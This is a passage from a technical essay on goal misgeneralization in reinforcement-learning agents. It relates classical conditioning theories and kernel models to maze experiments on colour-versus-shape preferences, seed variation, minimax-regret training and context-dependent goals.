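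| A alone and B alone | A and B together | 2*λ* | *λ* |
| A and B together | B alone | *λ*/2 | *λ*/2 |
| A alone, then A and B together | B alone | 0 | *λ*/4 |

In the first row, the pair is new, and in Pearce's theory half of each stimulus's strength generalizes to it. In the last row, the pair starts with *λ*/2 because of its similarity to A, so it acquires only another *λ*/2 of its own. Half of that generalizes to B, which gives B a strength of *λ*/4. B would have reached *λ*/2 without the earlier training on A, so Pearce's theory predicts partial blocking.

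For objects with one colour and one shape, both theories are kernel models. In Pearce's theory, the similarity is 1 for identical objects, 1/4 for objects that share one feature and 0 for objects that share neither. The representational salience of a single feature, *S*(1;2), is therefore 0.25, and the share of the colour–shape pair is 0.5. In the Rescorla–Wagner theory with equally salient features, these values are 0.5 and 0. The two theories are points on one scale, and a policy could lie anywhere between or beyond them.

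Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem implies that even Pearce's theory gives additive values to untrained combinations of familiar features. The theories differ in how much value each feature receives and in whether a trained object is worth more than the sum of its features. An experiment that tests mostly untrained objects will not easily distinguish the theories.

### Evidence from animals

Negative patterning is the most obvious problem for a purely additive theory. In this task, food follows a light alone or a tone alone, but not the two together. Animals can learn this rule, but an additive code cannot express it because it is an XOR. Rescorla and Wagner therefore added a configural cue, an extra stimulus that is present only when the light and tone occur together and acquires negative strength. This is equivalent to adding a conjunctive unit to an additive code.

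Pearce's theory does not need this addition. The light and the tone each acquire a strength of 2*λ*, and the pair acquires −2*λ*. Half of the pair's strength spreads to the light, which reduces the response to the light to *λ*. Half the strength of each single stimulus spreads to the pair, and the two halves together cancel the pair's negative strength, so the response to the pair is zero.

The theories also disagree about overshadowing after a single trial. *V*ₜ is zero at the start of training, so in the Rescorla–Wagner theory each stimulus gains as much on the first trial as it would alone. Overshadowing should therefore not appear yet, but Pearce and Bouton cite experiments in which it did. Pearce's theory attributes this to the test, where a single stimulus only partly resembles the pair from training. This partial resemblance also causes the memorization leak.

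An experiment with pigeons found another pattern that favours Pearce's theory. Food followed stimulus A and the pair BC, but not all three stimuli together. The Rescorla–Wagner theory adds the strengths of B and C, so it predicts that BC will be easier to distinguish from ABC than A will. The pigeons found BC harder to distinguish. Pearce's theory predicts this result because ABC has a similarity of 2/3 to BC and only 1/3 to A.

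Tests with new combinations of familiar stimuli, which come closest to cue-conflict tests, gave conflicting results, some supporting Pearce's theory and others supporting additive theories. Pearce and Bouton concluded that animals do associate whole patterns with rewards, but that it was too early to say whether all conditioning works this way. Individuals may also differ. *Sampling Capacity Underlies Individual Differences in Human Associative Learning* (Byrom and Murphy, 2014) found that people varied considerably in how well they learned a version of negative patterning, and that those who tended to process stimuli as wholes did better.

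### People learn both kinds of value

Learning about features is faster than learning about whole objects. A reward for choosing a red square can update the values of both red and square, which then apply to other objects, while learning about whole objects updates only the value of the red square. Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues (2017), in *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision*, argue that people learn the values of features mainly for this reason. In simulations, a feature-based learner did better at first if features predicted the objects' values reasonably well, but an object-based learner eventually did better.

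The researchers tested this with four coloured shapes whose reward probabilities changed every 48 trials. There were four objects and four features, so learning about features did not reduce the number of values to remember. Models that learned about features matched people's choices better when feature values predicted object values well, while models that learned about objects did better when feature values predicted them poorly. The researchers excluded 28 of the 92 participants because their performance was no better than chance, so the results cover only people who learned the task.

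In two further experiments, participants estimated fixed reward probabilities during the task, and features predicted these probabilities imperfectly. With nine objects, the weight of object values in the estimates, relative to feature values, rose from 0.32 early on to 0.62 at the end. With 16 objects, it rose only from 0.17 to 0.24. The larger set gave people more values to learn, but its features also predicted reward better, so it is unclear which difference kept people relying on features.

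The same order appears when one feature and one combination of features are both informative. *Computational mechanisms of distributed value representations and mixed learning strategies* reports that 67 participants learned the informative feature quickly and the informative combination more slowly.

Ballard, Wagner and McClure (2019), in *Hippocampal pattern separation supports reinforcement learning*, used a task in which learning a separate value for each feature did not help. Participants had to press a button quickly when a target appeared. The target followed on 70% of trials with the pair AB or the single stimulus C, but on only 30% of trials with the pair AC or the single stimulus B. An additive rule would need a positive value for A to rank AB above B, and a negative value for A to rank AC below C. Participants nevertheless learned to respond faster after AB and C than after AC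 and B.

The model that best fitted participants' reaction times combined feature-based and conjunctive learning. When it updated the value of one stimulus, it also applied a fraction of that update, 0.44 on average, to others that shared a feature. This suggests that people kept spreading value through shared features even though doing so made the task harder. Brain scans suggested that the conjunctive part came from the hippocampus, which produced stable and distinct patterns for the different stimuli, while several cortical areas responded more similarly to stimuli that shared a feature.

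In the task of Farashahi and colleagues, people shifted towards valuing whole objects when feature values kept giving wrong predictions. Training on yellow lines never produces such errors, so agents that learned like these participants would probably keep valuing the features separately. But kernel models can assign value to the combination of yellow and line even when the task doesn't require it, so we can't infer from the human results how much value an agent's network will assign to that combination.

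People don't always add feature values, either. In *Affect-congruent attention modulates generalized reward expectations*, participants judged new combinations of cues whose separate values they had learned. Their judgments were closer to the average of the values than to the sum, as configural theories predict. In a maze where every object has one colour and one shape, the average is half the sum, so both rules rank the objects in the same order.

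### Preferences of 298 maze agents

Brown and Young's maze experiments are the most thorough study of this question in artificial agents. Their agents trained in random 8-by-8 mazes, where they received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. Each of the 12 possible goals was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, then produced another 96 by training copies of these agents on second goals. The remaining 190 agents also saw distractors, objects that give no reward.

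The researchers tested each agent on 24 objects, some with one of two new shapes and some in green, a colour that had never been a goal. Each agent attempted 100 mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs of objects, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first or whether it ran out of time.

The agents mostly ranked these objects consistently, although training did not require them to. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object one score, so that the odds of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This doesn't show that the agents valued features, because the scores could take any values, and a red cross could score high even if the agent cared about neither red nor crosses.

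The researchers measured each feature's influence by averaging the scores of all objects with that colour or shape. Shape usually had more influence than colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The influence of red therefore depends on the shape it was paired with in training, as one would expect from overshadowing.

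Values from the first stage of training usually persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage no longer rewarded either feature. Agents whose goals had included a larger number of distinct features also pursued a wider range of objects.

The second stage produced a form of blocking. After training on a red diamond, an agent that then trained on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Some agents' performance did not drop at all at the switch because they already pursued a feature of the new goal, which left little error to drive learning about its other feature.

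The blocking Brown and Young found was much stronger when the two goals shared a feature than when they did not. They note that neural networks can also become less able to learn as training continues, but that general loss should affect both cases, so it doesn't explain the blocking on its own.

Reversing the order in which an agent trained on the two goals could also substantially change its final values if the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect if they did not. Two agents trained on the same goals can therefore have different preferences.

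### Predicting values from training

Brown and Young built a model called latent policy gradients that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network with ten variables, *w*, and simulates how training changes those variables.

A list *φ* describes each object with ten zeros and ones, one for every colour and shape, and has a 1 for each of the object's two features. The object's value is

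*v* = *φ* · *Mw*,

where *M* is a ten-by-ten matrix that determines how quickly the model learns about each feature, and how learning about one feature affects the others. Since *φ* picks out one colour and one shape, *v* is always the sum of a colour value and a shape value, so the model assumes that values are additive.

If the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability *p* = e^*v*/(1 + e^*v*). The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of reaching nothing, which has a value of 0. Simulated training changes *w* to increase

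*J* = *p* + *τh*(*p*), with *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The term *h*(*p*) is largest when *p* is 1/2, so a larger *τ* makes the simulated agent less reliable. We can find the effect of a small change in *w* by multiplying three factors:

- *J* changes with *p* at the rate 1 + *τ* log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which equals 1 − *τv*, since (1 − *p*)/*p* is e^(−*v*).
- *p* changes with *v* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*).
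- *v* changes with *w* in the direction *M*ᵀ*φ*, where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns swapped.

The gradient is therefore

(1 − *τv*) *p*(1 − *p*) *M*ᵀ*φ*.

Training stops changing the variables when the goal's value reaches 1/*τ*. The term 1 − *τv* equals *τ*(1/*τ* − *v*), which is the Rescorla–Wagner error with *λ* = 1/*τ*, multiplied by *τ*. The colour and the shape again share one error, so the model produces overshadowing and blocking without a special rule for either.

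All the steps in one stage point in the same direction, so the final variables must equal the starting ones, *w*₀, plus some multiple of *M*ᵀ*φ*. The multiple that gives the goal a value of 1/*τ* leads to

*w* = *w*₀ + [(1/*τ* − *v*₀)/|*M*ᵀ*φ*|²] *M*ᵀ*φ*,

where *v*₀ is the goal's value before this stage and |*M*ᵀ*φ*|² is the sum of the squared entries of *M*ᵀ*φ*. Geometrically, the variables that give the goal the right value form a flat surface in ten-dimensional space, and training moves *w* to the nearest point on it. This is called a projection. A second stage projects the result onto the surface for the second goal. Old values persist because each projection makes the smallest change that satisfies the new goal.

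When there is a distractor, each step also moves *w* in the direction that makes the distractor less attractive. If the goal and the distractor are both red, the two effects partly cancel for red, and more of the value goes to the goal's shape.

### A worked example

Suppose that *w* starts at zero and an agent trains on one goal, *φ*. The model then gives another object, *φ*′, the value

(1/*τ*) (*φ*′ · *MM*ᵀ*φ*)/(*φ* · *MM*ᵀ*φ*).

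*MM*ᵀ is a table of similarities between features, and it acts as the kernel. Brown and Young fitted *M*, *τ* and a common starting value to the preferences of all 298 agents. They obtained a *τ* of 0.698, so the value of a fully learned goal is 1/0.698, or 1.43. Part of the fitted similarity table is:

| | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 |
| Blue | −0.477 | −0.125 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 |
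| Ring | 0.449 | −1.456 |

An object's similarity to the red cross is the sum of the four numbers in the rows for its two features. The red cross scores 4.516 − 0.414 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 12.57, a blue cross 7.87 and a red ring 3.10. After training on the red cross, the model's agent values the blue cross at 1.43 × 7.87/12.57 = 0.90 and the red ring at 0.35. In a maze with both objects, it reaches the blue cross 50% of the time, the red ring 29% and neither 21%. These fitted values correspond to the invented ones in the earlier red-cross illustration, but the model has no pair term.

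The fitted starting value for each variable is −0.372 rather than zero, which reflects that untrained agents don't pursue objects. With this starting value, the blue cross is worth 0.57 and the red ring −1.34. The agent now reaches the cross 58% of the time and the ring only 9% of the time, so the starting value matters almost as much as the similarities.

The next table shows the model's predictions for agents that train on a red cross, a red ring or both, again starting from zero for simplicity.

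| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.11 |
| Red ring | 0.62 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Ring reaches a value of 0.82 if the agent trains only on the red ring, but 0.50 if it has already trained on the red cross. The earlier training gives red some value, which leaves less for ring to acquire. The cross keeps most of its value, so the agent would choose a blue cross over a blue ring even though its latest goal was a ring. Reversing the training order reverses this preference. In both cases, red acquires the most value because both stages reward it, so an incidental colour that stays the same throughout training could outweigh a naturally stronger shape.

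The model also predicts preferences after types of training it was not fitted on. Brown and Young measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted choice frequencies match the observed ones. When they fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and applied it to agents with two, the error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for random guessing and 0.264 for a version that considered only the last stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.202, so order has an effect in particular cases but explains only a small part of the overall variation.

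When fitted to all the agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs, excluding near-ties. Accuracy fell to 79% when the researchers counted only the mazes in which the agent reached one of the objects. Part of the model's success therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will reach an object at all.

### How additive the values are

Brown and Young also fitted values directly to each agent's choices, which shows how well any additive model could do. The table gives the errors for all 298 agents.

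| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 |
| Latent policy gradients, from training history | 0.151 |
| Best value for each feature, fitted to each agent | 0.125 |
| Best score for each object, fitted to each agent | 0.092 |

The best single score per object improves on guessing by 0.276. The best additive feature values achieve about 88% of that improvement (0.243), and the model based on training history achieves about 79%.

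The remaining 12% is an unreliable measure of conjunctive value. The fit with a score for each object uses 24 numbers per agent instead of 10, so it would match the data slightly better even if values were perfectly additive. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. Each agent's results contain 552 independent frequencies, two for each pair of objects, so the 15 extra degrees of freedom (one of the ten feature values is redundant) should reduce the error by only about 3% if they fit only noise. The actual reduction was 26%. But the rest could have causes other than conjunctive value. Black objects might be harder to see in some shapes than in others, and values that add up on one scale may not add up on the model's logarithmic scale.

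The 88% is also weak evidence that the agents' codes are additive. An agent with one training goal sees its goal object in only 23 of the 276 test pairs, and an agent with two different goals sees at least one of them in 45. If similarity depends only on which features objects share, as in the kernel theory, then without distractors an additive model can describe all the other test pairs perfectly, however conjunctive the code is. The feature pair's share of the value would affect only 8% to 16% of the test pairs.

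A more direct test would compare a trained object with its parts. For an agent trained on a red cross, one could add the scores of the red cross and the blue ring, then subtract those of the red ring and the blue cross. The result is zero if values are additive and positive if the trained combination is worth more than the sum of its features. Brown and Young don't report this comparison, but other researchers could make it with the data they released.

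Brown and Young added pairwise terms to a simpler version of their model, in which learning about one feature does not affect the others. This reduced its error from 0.177 to 0.161, which is some evidence for conjunctive value. But the terms also seem to let each object have its own starting value before training, which could improve the predictions without any learning about combinations. The full model, which lets features affect each other but has no pairwise terms, had an even lower error of 0.151. Brown and Young did not add pairwise terms to the full model, so it is unclear whether these would explain anything that the effects between features do not.

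All of these agents used the same architecture and training algorithm, and the objects were images of 16 by 16 pixels, so the advantage of crosses may be specific to how this kind of network processes these images. Each agent also had only one random seed, whereas *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* trained 100 agents with different seeds. Averaging over many goals makes the general patterns more reliable, but an individual agent's preference could still be largely due to chance.

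Brown and Young also inferred the similarity table entirely from behaviour. Its large entry for crosses means that training on a cross strongly affects later choices, though the network may not represent crosses strongly in any layer. Nobody has compared the table with the activity inside these agents, which would show whether measuring how the network encodes objects could have predicted the agents' preferences.

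## Why agents trained the same way can follow different features

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their results don't show how much identically trained agents differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied this for the yellow line in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. Agents that differed only in their random seed often pursued different objects, apparently because of how the images encode yellow.

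### A simpler maze

The original test had a flaw that weakens its result. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it, which leaves each square of the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the line disappeared completely about half the time, but the gem only 20% of the time. So the agent may often have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

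The simplified maze is always five by five squares, so each object is about 13 pixels wide and its shape is visible. It has no dead ends, so an agent never has to cross one object to reach the other. Every object has a pure colour, with the red, green and blue channels each fully on or fully off. Training an agent takes about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours.

The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent was tested on the same 1,000 new levels. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. Even when the second object was invisible, an agent heading to a yellow line stepped on it about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of levels counts as a full preference.

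Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several capable agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. It would be strange to conclude that these agents cared about colour in the first test and shape in the second.

### Yellow is red and green

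The network receives color as three grids of numbers, one per channel, so a yellow object is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent can find the yellow line through either channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that each agent chooses between them arbitrarily, although some use both.

A small additive model shows how this could produce the results. Suppose being bright in the red channel adds *R* to an object's value, being bright in the green channel adds *G*, and being a line adds *L*. The numbers below are invented.

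| Object | Value | Agent that mostly uses green (*R* = 0.1, *G* = 0.6, *L* = 0.3) | Agent that mostly uses red (*R* = 0.6, *G* = 0.1, *L* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | *R* + *G* + *L* | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Yellow gem | *R* + *G* | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red line | *R* + *L* | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Green line | *G* + *L* | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Red gem | *R* | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Neither agent changes what it values between tests. The first agent prefers the yellow gem to the red line, but prefers the green line to the yellow gem. The second agent has the opposite preference in each test.

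The yellow gem and the red line are both bright in the red channel, so *R* cancels out when the agent chooses between them. In this model, the original test compared shape with the green channel rather than with colour as a whole.

With the game's usual background textures, most agents preferred the gem to the red line, which suggests that they relied on green. The researchers attribute this to the textures, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels. When they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

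If the account is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Across the 100 agents, the two preferences were related in this way, with an *R*² of 0.56, meaning that one explained 56% of the variation in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit, but the additive model does not necessarily predict one. The first preference depends on *G* − *R* and the second on *G* − *L*. If *R* and *G* vary independently and equally across agents while *L* stays the same, the expected *R*² is only 0.5. It would be 1 if every agent divided a fixed total between *R* and *G*. The observed value is therefore compatible with the channel account, though it doesn't rule out that agents also differed in how much they valued shape.

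Other results are harder to explain. Some agents became less capable when the alternative to the yellow gem was a blue line, even though they could have gone to the gem. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel. When these agents were given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. The researchers had expected them to prefer the yellow line, since it is just as bright in the red channel and has the right shape. One untested explanation is that some agents had learned to treat brightness in the green channel as evidence against the goal, for example because it helped them tell the red line from the walls or from the mouse that represents the agent.

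### Whose features count

Whether a code looks conjunctive depends on the features the experimenter chooses, such as "colour" and "shape". A unit that is active only for yellow objects has pure selectivity if yellow counts as a single feature. In terms of the red and green channels, the same unit computes red AND green. Its activity (1 for yellow, 0 for red, green and black) has the same conjunctive component as that of a unit that responds only to red crosses.

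A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and see a conjunctive component where there is none. Suppose they describe each object only by whether it is yellow and whether it is a line, and test the first agent in the table with a yellow line, a yellow gem, a green line and a red gem. If the agent's values were additive in these two features, the yellow line and the red gem together would be worth as much as the yellow gem and the green line. But the first pair is worth 1.1 and the second 1.6. The difference of −0.5 looks like a strong conjunctive component, although the agent's values are a plain sum over channels and shape. Replacing the green line with a red one removes the difference.

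Even an experiment that balances colours and shapes perfectly can be misleading, because an image combines the two by multiplication. A pixel is bright in the red channel only if the object covers that pixel and contains red. For example, a unit might add up the red channel over one square of a maze with a black background. If a line covers 20 pixels, a gem covers 60 and a fully bright pixel counts as 1, the unit's activity is 20 for a red line, 60 for a red gem and 0 for a green object of either shape. Shape therefore affects the unit only when the object is red. The shape coefficient and the conjunctive coefficient are both −10, so the abstraction score of Yang and colleagues would be 0, the same as for a code with a separate unit for each object, even though this unit is just a weighted sum of the network's inputs and has learned nothing about combinations.

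Measuring conjunctive coding in a policy therefore requires a baseline, such as the same measurement on the raw pixels. It also requires features that the network can treat separately. A researcher could measure "yellow" and "line" accurately and still fail to predict that the agent will ignore yellow things in favour of green lines.

### Rare agents and ordinary variation

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. One very capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, which no other capable agent did. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another agent performed worse than random movement when each line was bright in only one channel, but strongly favoured purple lines, which are bright in red and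 blue. It may have needed two bright channels at once, which would make its code conjunctive in the network's own inputs.

The researchers say such outliers occur about once in 500 agents, but this estimate is very rough, because one case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. They also searched many preferences for anything unusual, so they were likely to find something.

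Other kinds of networks show similar variation when several solutions fit the training data. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) compared 15 image classifiers that differed only in their seed and had nearly identical accuracy. On average, the networks matched objects by shape rather than colour 62.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. They call this variation large, but one standard deviation is only two or three of the test's 50 image sets. All the networks leaned towards shape on average, so the seed changed the strength of their bias much more than its direction.

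The effect on unfamiliar data can be much larger. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six versions of a speech recognition model whose word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings but by 8.57 points on a different collection. The version with the lowest error on the familiar recordings had the highest error on the different collection, so choosing the agent with the best training score does not reliably avoid a bad seed. Some outliers can be spotted during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that two of nine retrained language models behaved very differently from the rest, and both had sudden spikes in their training error.

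If the seed matters this much, the architecture and the reward aren't enough to forecast an individual agent's behaviour, and measuring its internal activity could help. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, although their models are classifiers and have no goals. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could fit the training data by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or that the parentheses were properly nested. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings of the training type, but on strings where the two rules give different answers, they followed different rules depending on their depth, their seed and the penalty on large weights.

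Li and colleagues looked for parts of each network that tracked nesting in familiar strings. Models with such parts usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, and knowing which models had them improved predictions of behaviour beyond what the training settings alone allowed. Some of these parts suppressed the nesting rule in the model's answers, so a part that helps predict a behaviour doesn't necessarily cause it.

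### Why shape wins in another maze

Brown and Young found that shape usually outweighs colour, but most agents in the yellow-line experiments appear to follow colour. Four differences between the mazes could explain the conflicting results.

Rendering probably matters in the original experiment, where an object in the largest mazes was at most a few pixels. It can't be the whole explanation, because agents in the simplified maze still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Objects in that maze were about 13 pixels wide, not much smaller than the 16 pixels in Brown and Young's mazes.

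The training object is a better explanation. Yellow is bright in two channels, so an agent has two ways to detect a yellow goal by colour. Brown and Young used black, red and blue, and red and blue each occupy only one channel. The shapes also differ in strength. In the similarity table that Brown and Young fitted to all their agents, a feature's similarity with itself is 8.9 for crosses and 6.1 for plusses and rings, but only 3.5 for diamonds, which is lower than the 4.5 for red and 4.8 for blue. So the general preference for shape holds for three of the four training shapes, and a thin diagonal line could easily be another exception.

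Background has a clear effect in both mazes. Black, the colour of Brown and Young's maze walls, has a self-similarity of only 1.6, so agents trained on black objects mostly generalized by shape. In the yellow-line maze, changing the background changed which channel the agents used. Image classifiers are also sensitive to backgrounds. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) used pictures like the cat with elephant skin and gradually removed the texture around the object. They measured whether a network's internal activity for a picture was more similar to its activity for a picture with the same shape or for one with the same texture. This measure is close to what the kernel theory needs for its predictions. Every network shifted towards shape as the background faded, and ResNet-50, a standard network, went from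 choosing shape 2% of the time to slightly more than half the time.

The size of that shift varied considerably between networks, which suggests that architecture and training method matter too. With no background texture, several transformers chose shape 70–80% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels almost always did. An untrained ResNet-50 also strongly favoured shape, so some of the bias can exist before any learning. Tartaglini and colleagues compared shape with texture, so their results may not carry over to colour.

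The two groups of maze agents also had different architectures. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a residual network from an earlier system called IMPALA, and Brown and Young used a simpler network with three convolutional layers. Neither team trained the other's network in its own maze, so the effect of architecture is unknown. The evidence that the training object and the background matter is stronger, because changing them changed the results within a single set-up.

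### How much varied data an agent needs

Training on levels that separate the goal from its proxy can overcome these biases, and sometimes a small number of such levels is enough. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When 2% of levels were like this, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end of the level far less often than when none were, and larger shares helped more.

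An agent often touches coins by accident, so counting the coins it collects exaggerates how strongly it pursues them. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, named after the game, an agent trained in the usual way collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Only the difference of about four percentage points suggests that the trained agent was aiming for the coin. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental contact by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

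Less variation can be enough if it is the right kind. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and it then pursued coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese near the top right corner of a maze, they had to make the region containing the cheese quite large before the agent stopped using location as a proxy. The 2% figure is therefore specific to CoinRun, not a general safety margin.

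### Searching for levels where the proxy fails

If informative levels are rare, a training method can search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study minimax-regret training, which does this without requiring knowledge of the proxy. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the aim is to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

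Ordinary training may produce a proxy-seeking policy if only 1% of levels penalize it, because those levels barely lower its average return. But if returns range from 0 to 1, the policy's regret in those levels can be as high as 1, so the regret-maximizing adversary will keep choosing them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within *ε* of the minimax-regret optimum is also within *ε* of the best possible return on any mixture of the same levels, including the mixture it meets after training. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within *ε* of this optimum therefore has a regret of at most *ε* in every level, and so on average over any mixture. When a policy can see only part of a level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

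The theorem assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels and that the reward is correct in them. The theorem doesn't help if every available level contains a yellow line. The designer would have to allow levels with red lines or yellow gems and decide which of these to reward, which means specifying the goal that the original training left open.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. The share of levels that separated the true goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents in the first and third worlds pursued the proxy unless this share was around 10%. In the second, 1% was enough to prevent this.

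The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, agents trained with each of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were informative, and some methods worked with fewer. The most advanced method also edits levels to create similar ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it worked well in all three worlds at every share of informative levels above zero.

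In practice, that number is usually unknown, so a more realistic version of the method estimated it using the highest return the agent had achieved in a level. In the world with keys and chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by luck in the informative levels, so the method underestimated the agent's regret and did worse than ordinary training. Current methods approach the ideal described by the theorem only when they can estimate regret well.

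### Does varied data change the code or the readout?

Varied training levels could teach the network to represent the coin better, or teach its final layer to give more weight to an existing representation of it. In the kernel theory only the second is possible, because the code is fixed and extra data improves generalization by changing how the readout divides value among features. If the same code can support either goal, a forecast of which goal the policy will follow must take into account the readout or the data used to train it, as well as the code.

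Most of the direct evidence comes from supervised classifiers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined image classifiers that relied on an incidental feature. Even when a classifier got every image wrong in the group where that feature was most misleading, a new readout could recover the relevant feature from the classifier's internal activity. Retraining only the last layer on data without the misleading correlation greatly improved performance. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that a training method designed to protect the worst-performing groups owed most of its advantage to better last-layer weights and had not learned a better representation.

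This does not always work. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that ordinary training learns the relevant features well only if they predict the label with much less noise than the incidental ones. Otherwise, training can leave the network with worse features than it started with, and a new readout cannot restore what is missing. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that retraining the last layer could help on medical images but still left the classifier susceptible to misleading correlations.

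For agents, the evidence is only indirect. Langosco and colleagues found that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, but those estimates are an output, so the finding doesn't show whether earlier layers encoded the coin. The agent collected coins slightly more often than chance, which suggests that those layers did encode it, at least weakly. In the yellow-line mazes, shape is visible in the pixels, and even agents that mostly follow a colour channel seem to use shape when that channel doesn't distinguish the objects. A new readout might therefore be enough to make these agents seek lines.

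The CoinRun and grid-world experiments can't settle the question, because the varied levels were available throughout training and could have changed every layer. A better test would be to take a CoinRun agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end, freeze all but its last layer, and continue training with coins in random places. If it pursued coins as reliably as an agent trained on varied levels from the start, the frozen layers must already have encoded what the last layer needed.

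## Goals that switch with context

Most of the agents described so far kept the same preferences in every maze. A policy can also have a context-dependent goal, pursuing one thing when some incidental feature is present and another when it is absent. For example, an agent might seek crosses in mazes with a black background and rings in mazes with a grey one. If tested only on black backgrounds, it would appear to seek crosses in every maze.

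### When a switch needs an interaction

Let *k* be +1 for a black background and −1 for a grey one, and let *o* be +1 for a cross and −1 for a ring. The value of an object to the agent is then

*v* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*k* + *b*₂*o* + *b*₃*ko*,

which has the same form as the earlier formula for a unit's activity. A cross is worth 2(*b*₂ + *b*₃*k*) more than a ring. If values are additive, *b*₃ is zero and this difference is the same on both backgrounds. The background can make both objects more attractive, but it can't change which one the agent prefers. The preference reverses only if *b*₃ is larger than *b*₂, ignoring their signs.

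*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) gives a general formula for rewards that change with context. An ordinary reward function might add up a few features, such as an object's distance from a laptop, using fixed weights. The proposed function also takes the whole state of the environment as input, so the fullness of a cup can change how much its distance from the laptop matters. The function learns which parts of the state act as context, so nobody has to label them.

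A policy network that switches goals also needs a conjunctive component. Suppose there is a cross on one side of the agent and a ring on the other. The agent should go left if the background is black and the cross is on the left, or if the background is grey and the ring is on the left. This is an XOR of background and arrangement, so no readout of an additive code can produce it. Some layer before the readout must combine the two, but the agent's behaviour does not show which one.

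An agent can more easily stop pursuing a goal when the context changes than switch to a different goal. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a cross on a black background is worth 1, and a grey background subtracts 2 from the value of every object. The agent then seeks crosses on black backgrounds and nothing on grey ones, even though *b*₃ is zero.

### Noise, mixtures and hidden contexts

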